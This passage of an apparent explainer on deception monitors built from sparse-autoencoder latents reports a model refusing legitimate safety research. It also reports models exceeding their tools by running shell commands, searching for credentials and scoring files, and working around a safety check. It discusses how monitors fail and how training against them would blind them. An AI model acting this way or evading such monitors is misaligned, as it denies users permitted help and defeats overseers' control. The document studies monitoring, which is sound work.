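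1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 0.0198

| Monitor | Harmful transcripts caught | False alarms | Alarms per harmful transcript caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 7 | 100 | 15 |
| Twenty latents, any fires | 9.5 | 1,980 | 209 |

On average, the group catches 2.5 more harmful transcripts than the single latent, but it raises about 750 extra false alarms for each additional transcript caught. If a review takes five minutes, reviewers need 9 hours to check the single latent's alarms and 166 hours to check the group's.

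Assuming that the latents misfire independently is pessimistic, because related latents probably share many of their errors. A crime novel, for example, could activate several of them at once. The twenty latents would produce 100 false alarms if they all misfired on the same transcripts, and at worst 2,000 if no two ever misfired together. Finding the actual number requires measuring the false-alarm rate of the whole group.

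Longer transcripts are also more likely to trigger false alarms. A latent that misfires on one token in a million will raise a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless transcripts with 1,000 tokens and on 4.9% of those with 50,000. A threshold that works for short conversations can therefore be far too low for long tasks.

### One threshold for the whole group

A developer can set the threshold so that the group produces only as many false alarms as reviewers can handle. If that limit is 100, each of the twenty latents may misfire on only 0.005% of harmless transcripts, a twentieth of the earlier rate. The higher threshold will miss some harmful transcripts, and the number depends on how those transcripts activate the group's latents.

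Suppose that each latent's peak activation follows a normal distribution across harmless transcripts, independently of the other latents, and that each harmful transcript raises just one of the twenty by about 4.7 standard deviations, with a different latent for each form of deception. A threshold of 3.1 standard deviations then gives the figures in the table. Raising it to 3.9 cuts the false alarms to 100 and the recall to about 80%. At 100 false alarms, the group catches 8 harmful transcripts and the single latent catches 7, which is a much smaller improvement than the jump from 70% to 95% suggested.

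Adding up the twenty activations works very badly in this case, because nineteen of them contribute only noise. The result reverses if each harmful transcript raises all twenty latents slightly. The table shows how many harmful transcripts each rule catches when it allows 100 false alarms.

| Rule | One latent rises by 4.7 standard deviations | All twenty rise by 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
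| Any latent passes the threshold | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| The sum passes the threshold | 0.2 | 9.2 |

A learned combination can adapt to whichever pattern appears in the data and give less weight to a latent that often fires on harmless fiction. But no weighted sum does well in the first column, where the rule has to respond to a single strong latent. Learning the weights also requires labelled harmful transcripts. Real ones are scarce, so developers mostly have to create artificial ones, and the weights may then reflect how those were written.

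Real latents do not follow normal distributions. Most are zero on most harmless text, which makes sums less noisy than in this model. But their occasional strong activations weaken the "any" rule by requiring a higher threshold.

A developer can also keep the sensitive rule and add a second check. If a language model reads every flagged transcript and dismisses 95% of the false alarms and 5% of the real cases, the twenty latents leave 9 hits and 99 false alarms. In this example, the second check helps more than any change to the threshold.

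### Latents in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic uses latents in the audits it publishes in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used contrastive prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. Contrastive prompts come in pairs that differ in the concept of interest and are otherwise as similar as possible. Latents that activate on only one prompt in a pair are candidates for the group.

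Anthropic turned this into a monitoring procedure in its audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It automatically generated contrastive pairs for concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Researchers added other latents they had noticed while reading suspicious transcripts. They then sampled transcripts during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and recorded the latents' maximum activation on each. They flagged a transcript if this value fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.

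Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers discarded clusters in which a latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the worst cases themselves. Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Opus 4.7.

In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored. In another, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands. Latents for "security bypass" and for stealthy investigation fired as it did so.

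These cases show that latents can lead reviewers to behaviour worth knowing about. Anthropic presents them as case studies, without recall or false-alarm rates, so readers cannot tell how much the procedure missed. A threshold at the 99th percentile also produces many alarms. Applied to a single score, it flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, or 1,000 in 100,000. Twenty independent latents, each with its own such threshold, would flag 18%. Without the clustering and filtering, there would be too many flagged transcripts for any team to read.

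### Averaging over a turn

Even one flagged transcript can be hard to interpret, because an ordinary SAE produces a separate set of activations for every token. With 50 active latents per token, a 500-token reply gives 25,000 activations to inspect, many of which concern grammar or word choice.

Der and colleagues first tried training an SAE to reconstruct the mean of the model's activations over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. With this SAE, the same reply activates about 50 latents in total. They trained this SAE and an ordinary one on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large collection of chatbot conversations.

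In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9, and the model answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent was far more useful to an auditor because it was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two kinds of SAE on a larger set of turns. Given only the active latents, it picked the correct turn from ten candidates 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one. Ordinary latents often reveal specific words, which makes this task easy. The judge preferred the turn-averaged set of latents 77% of the time when asked which set described the turn more completely.

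Der and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and neither test measures detection. For a monitor, averaging over each turn would reduce false alarms on long transcripts, since each latent could misfire only once per turn instead of once per token. But it could hide brief events. Five deceptive tokens in a turn of 500 make up only 1% of the average. A monitor might therefore need both kinds of SAE, the turn-averaged one to assess the character of a whole reply and the ordinary one to detect a single suspicious command.

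### Representing deception and deceiving

Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into latents for lying and power-seeking when they first reported them in a production model. A model can represent the concept of lying, or be able to lie, without lying to anyone. The system cards contain several cases where this distinction changes how an alarm should be interpreted.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one case in which a user asked the model to help build a tool that would make safety tests look more realistic, so that a model could not tell it was being tested. This is legitimate research, but Opus 4.6 refused. Latents for harmful requests and for deception were active on the user's message, before the model had written anything. Anthropic therefore interprets them as reflecting the model's view of the request rather than its own intentions.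 A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a deception latent fired would have flagged the model even though it openly declined to help.

Ignoring the user's tokens would remove only some of these alarms, because a reply that discusses deception can activate the same latents. A better test is to look for latents that are active on the reply but were not active on the request. Anthropic used this comparison to check whether the model's stated reason for refusing was a cover story, and found no newly active latents for concealment or false excuses.

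Latents that fire during the model's own actions are more informative, but they still don't establish its intentions. An automatic safety check stopped an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model left the setting out and added a comment telling the user to supply it when starting the program. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired as it wrote this, although the text mentioned none of these things. Another tool, which turns activations into short plain-language descriptions, suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the model getting around a check, but not a belief that this was wrong.

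The same latent can even push behaviour in opposite directions. In an episode where the model searched for login credentials it had not been given, researchers changed the strength of an "unsafe and risky code" latent. Weakening it reduced the searching because the model no longer considered that approach, while strengthening it reduced the searching because the model called the task unsafe and refused. High activity can therefore precede either a risky action or a refusal. An alarm from such a latent is a good reason to read the transcript, but it is weak evidence on its own that the model has done something wrong.

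### Groups compared with linear probes

When a developer can name and label the concept in advance, the obvious alternative to a group of latents is a linear probe on the raw activations. Peng and colleagues' position paper on SAEs reviews two large comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and on the latents of an SAE for the same model. They also varied the class balance, the amount of data and the number of wrong labels, but the classifiers trained on latents did not outperform the others in any setting. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simple methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then announced that it would give SAE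 research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues' explanation is that an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its latents contain less information than the activations themselves. A probe trained on the activations with enough good labels can use all the information in the latents as well as the information they leave out.

Monitors, however, have to work on cases unlike their training data. A probe could lose its advantage there if the extra information consists of accidental patterns. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested this for deception in Gemma 2 27B. They trained two logistic regression probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of invented, omitted and exaggerated facts, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. One probe used the raw activations at layer 31, and the other used all 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer. The table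 gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) and the recall at the default threshold.

| Kind of lie | AUROC, activations | AUROC, latents | Recall, activations | Recall, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
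| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The latents did about as well as the activations or slightly worse, but neither would make a usable monitor. Both tended to rate denials of hazardous knowledge as more honest than truthful answers. The recall of 0.93 is also misleading, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.67 can reach it only by flagging at least 28% of honest answers, which would mean about 28,000 false alarms in 100,000 transcripts.

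Moustafa and colleagues used the entire SAE, so their result does not show how well a chosen group would work. A small group gives the classifier less information, but also fewer accidental patterns to learn. Some evidence suggests that this second effect can be large. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them in three new situations. The AUROC was 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm earlier insider trading, 0.706 when it reported on its trading, and 0.606 when it deliberately did badly on a test. Probes trained on the new situations scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the information and the original probes had relied on the wrong directions.

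Yoo and Skapars then limited the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. When they chose the components using labels from the new situation, 8 to 15 were enough to come close to the performance of a probe trained on that situation. Without those labels, a language model chose 19 components by reading the examples at each end of every component and judging whether the contrast would apply in other situations. Using these components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for deliberate underperformance.

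A researcher assembling a group of latents also selects directions by their meaning. Latents are usually easier to describe than principal components, so a group of them might transfer at least as well. But Yoo and Skapars tested one language model and one source of training data, and they did not try the method with latents.

### Monitors with the same number of false alarms

A fair comparison holds every monitor to the same limit on false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) makes this comparison for harmful requests, using 15 language models and 38 ways of detecting harm from their activations. The test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that the harmful ones looked harmless and vice versa. For example, some harmful requests included a persuasive justification, and some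 harmless ones contained a violent-sounding word.

The researchers used the model's own refusals as the baseline. A typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
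| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31% |
| Classifier that sees only the text | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard scores a prompt by whether its activations are closer to the average for harmful or for harmless prompts. Neither Latent Guard, despite its name, nor any of the other 37 methods used SAE latents. All the activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on prompts similar to the training data, so a developer who tested only on such prompts would have had no warning of the results in the table.

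The best figure in the table also needs care, because the gain over refusals within a typical model was about 7 percentage points, less than the gap between the two medians. To see what the monitor had detected, the researchers looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that reflects only the prompt's harmfulness cannot match both decisions. Just before the reply, each model's score tended to follow its own decision, so the monitor was largely detecting whether the model was about to refuse. Many of the monitor's extra catches were refusals that the researchers' list of refusal phrases had missed. Of 135 checked replies to harmful prompts that the list had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

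The score of such a monitor depends on the model's plan to refuse, so a request that persuades the model to comply also lowers the score. This makes the monitor least useful when a developer needs it most. Monitors at the end of the request depended less on the model's decision, but they caught no more than the refusals did.

The choice of harmless prompts also changed the ranking. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless requests that sounded alarming, well-trained probes caught far more harmful prompts than refusals did. But at that threshold, a linear probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

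A group of latents should go through the same test, with a text classifier and the model's own behaviour as baselines. Even if the group catches more cases than a single latent does, that would not be enough to justify using it if a classifier without access to the model's internals does equally well.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they apply only to tasks like detection and steering, where someone names a concept and the method has to find or produce it. In discovery, the method has to propose the concept. A researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. A linear probe cannot answer such questions because it needs labels for a concept that nobody has proposed yet, whereas an SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts without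 needing labels.

Auditors face a similar question when they do not know what has gone wrong with a model. Anthropic compared latents between checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 (versions saved at different stages of post-training) and inspected those whose activity had changed most. Latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests, as intended. Latents for science-fiction AIs had become less active on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content had become more active across many tests, a change few people would have thought to check for with a probe.

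The argument has limits. Reviewers can use an SAE to discover a concept only if it has a recognisable latent, and a behaviour that was rare in the SAE's training data may not have one. Reviewers also choose which of the many changed latents look interesting. Finally, discovery and detection are less distinct than they sound. Peng and colleagues partly acknowledge this by citing newer work in which SAEs perform competitively on known concepts.

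In monitoring, latents can first alert a reviewer to an unexpected form of deception. The reviewer can then collect and label more examples, train a probe on them, and keep whichever detector, the latents or the probe, catches more deception with the same number of false alarms.

### Keeping a group reliable

A label such as "deception group" does not tell anyone how to rebuild or check the group. The developer needs to record the SAE, the labelled examples, the rule that selected the members, the rule that combines them and the data that set the threshold. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, show what the membership and combination rules can look like. They studied reward models, which score responses during a language model's training, and used the group to rank training data, not to monitor a model in use. For each latent, they compared its total activation on preferred responses,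 h⁺, with its total on rejected ones, h⁻:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all latents, keeps rarely active latents from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the latents with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 that it rated 5. To score a response, they added the activations of the members with positive s, subtracted those with negative s, and divided by the number of tokens. Another team could repeat every step, but a monitor would need a different combination rule, because strong activation of a latent for refusals can cancel equally strong activation of a latent for harmful content.

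After retraining the SAE, the developer has to select the group's latents again. Retraining the language model can also make the group unreliable, but this is easier to miss because the old SAE still runs and its latents still fire. Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents on Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour often changed during post-training. After either kind of retraining, the developer should repeat the tests on labelled examples and set a new threshold using fresh harmless transcripts.

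Overall recall can be high even when a group of latents misses every example of one form of deception. Suppose a test set contains 80 invented results, 15 omissions and 5 cover-ups. A group that catches all the inventions and omissions but none of the cover-ups has a recall of 95%. Reporting recall separately for each form makes this failure visible, but the estimates are uncertain when a form has few examples. Even if a group catches all 20 examples of one form, its true recall on that form could plausibly be as low as 86%.

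Recall also determines how much an auditor can conclude when a group of latents does not fire. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's explanation is a cover story, and the concealment latents do not fire. If the group fires on 70% of cover stories and never on honest explanations, the chance falls to 7%. If it fires on only 30% of cover stories, the chance is still 15%. The check on Opus 4.6's reason for refusing depends on recall. So does a similar argument about Claude Mythos Preview, which once ran a database search that revealed an answer it had been told not to look up. Anthropic took the absence of worrying latents during the search as a sign that this was an accident. The model was working on an unrelated problem at the time, which also suggests an accident, but the absence of those latents adds little evidence unless they usually fire on deliberate cheating.

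Training a model against its monitor would make inactive latents even less informative, because the model could learn to keep them inactive without changing its behavior. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that the latents revealed but never used their activity as a direct training signal.
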